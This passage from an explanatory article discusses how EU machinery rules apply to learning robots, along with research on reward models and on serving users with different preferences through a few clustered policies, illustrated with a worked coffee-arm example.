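The Regulation also covers substantial modifications, which are changes after sale that the manufacturer didn't foresee, that create or increase a danger, and that call for additional protection. Changing a weight through the manufacturer's own app presumably wouldn't count, because the manufacturer planned for it. The manufacturer would then have to account for every setting the app permits when designing the machine.

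Many home robots may fall outside these rules, because the Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover them. A robot arm that makes coffee in a café would probably count as machinery, but the same arm sold for home kitchens might count as a household appliance.

The EU's AI Act was also going to apply to AI that performs safety functions in machinery. In May 2026, negotiators agreed not to apply the Act directly to machinery and to let the European Commission add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation instead (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Omnibus*, 2026). Parliament approved the change on 16 June (Matheson, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*, 2026).

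Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece from August 2026, objects that this leaves a gap, since the Commission has until August 2028 to act. Until then, machinery manufacturers have no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on matters such as data governance and bias. The requirement to stay within defined limits still gives people important protection from a badly taught robot, because it applies to what the machine does, whatever data it learned from.

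### Robots without readable weights

Many newer robots use a large neural network to turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands, rather than planning with a weighted sum. The network may have billions of internal numbers, but none of them is the laptop weight, so a user can't inspect or reset it. Some safeguards still work. A separate controller can block commands that would break a fixed limit, test scenes show what the network does, and an undo button can restore a copy of the network saved before the last update. Inverse reward design is harder to apply because it needs a set of possible objectives and a way to predict what the robot would do under each one.

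One common way to adapt such a network is to train a second network to score behaviour as people do, then train the robot to get high scores. The alignment coefficient can check the scoring network. Muslimani and colleagues went further in 2026 and used a smoothed version of the coefficient to train it. For each pair of clips, the training software minimises

1 − y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the clips' total scores, y is 1 if the person preferred the first clip and −1 if the second, and α sets how sensitive the measure is to small differences. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no single answer can add more than 2 to the total error. If α is 1 and the network scores a clip 10 points above the one the person preferred, this measure gives an error of almost 2, while the standard measure gives an error of about 10, which keeps growing as the gap widens. This limits the damage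 from a mistaken click, but it also limits the effect of a user's one sincere objection to a rare, dangerous motion, because the software can't distinguish the two.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, wrong answers don't change which network is best, provided that each pair is more likely to get a right answer than a wrong one. In three standard simulated tasks, their method did at least as well as the standard one. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, it produced driving styles that matched the assigned preferences more distinctly. These tests were all in simulation. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot also shows that a scoring network can agree with nearly all of people's choices and still lead to bad behaviour.

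Other researchers adapt robots to individual users. *PrioriTouch* (2025) does this for people's preferences about contact with a robot's arm, and a 2026 project personalises assistive robots using spoken or written feedback from users with paralysis. But if every user ends up with a different network, the manufacturer has to test each network.

### A few robots for many users

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a compromise between training one policy (a rule for choosing actions) for everyone and training one for each user. The manufacturer trains a small number of policies and gives each user the one that suits them best. The paper mentions powered leg exoskeletons, which US regulators treat as medical devices that need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer can check three policies much more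 easily than one for every customer.

The method starts with recordings of behaviour that users have labelled good or bad. It first ignores the labels and trains a shared network to predict how each movement changes the robot's state. It then sets up K scoring models and repeats two steps:

- The software assigns each user to the model that best explains that user's labels.
- It retrains each model on the labels of its own users, and gives everyone else's labels a small influence so that a model with only two or three users doesn't fit their quirks too closely.

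Once the groups stop changing, the method trains one policy for each scoring model. Users with similar tastes share their data, so each person needs to label only 50 or 100 short recordings.

Kim and colleagues judge the result by three measures of welfare: average satisfaction, average satisfaction among the least satisfied 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls sharply if anyone is very dissatisfied. Suppose ten people in an office use the coffee arm. Seven want it to take the short route past their laptops, and three want it to keep well away. With invented satisfaction scores from 0 to 1, the measures are as follows.

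| | Average | Least satisfied 30% | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route for everyone (0.9 for seven people, 0.2 for three) | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Compromise route for everyone (0.6 each) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One policy for each group (0.9 each) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If there can be only one policy, choosing by the average gives the policy that suits the majority, while choosing by either of the other two measures gives the compromise. Allowing a second policy removes this conflict between the measures.

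The researchers tested the method with 30 scripted users and four simulated walking robots. With three or five policies and no labelling mistakes, it did better on all three measures than a single shared policy and better than methods that modelled each user separately. The separate models had too few labels to learn from. The advantage largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. But some users still did badly. For the four-legged robot, satisfaction averaged 0.47 over the versions with two, three and five policies, and only 0.17 among the least satisfied 30%. (At least one figure for a simplified version of the method must be a misprint, because its geometric mean is higher than its average.)

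The scripted users were also easy to group because they all cared about the same three qualities, including steadiness and energy use, and differed only in the weights. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, an earlier account of their study with 30 people, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) argue for a separate model for each person because averaging can suppress unusual preferences. If people differ as much over how a robot should carry coffee as those participants did over respectful behaviour, three or five policies will suit many of them poorly. Kim and colleagues plan to test the method with real preferences and physical robots.

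Grouping also doesn't settle what the arm should do when people from two groups sit at the same table. The arm could keep well away from the laptops whenever anyone who wants that is present, although this would take up a little of the others' time. That rule favours the more cautious person, and the manufacturer or the people at the table would have to decide whether to adopt it.
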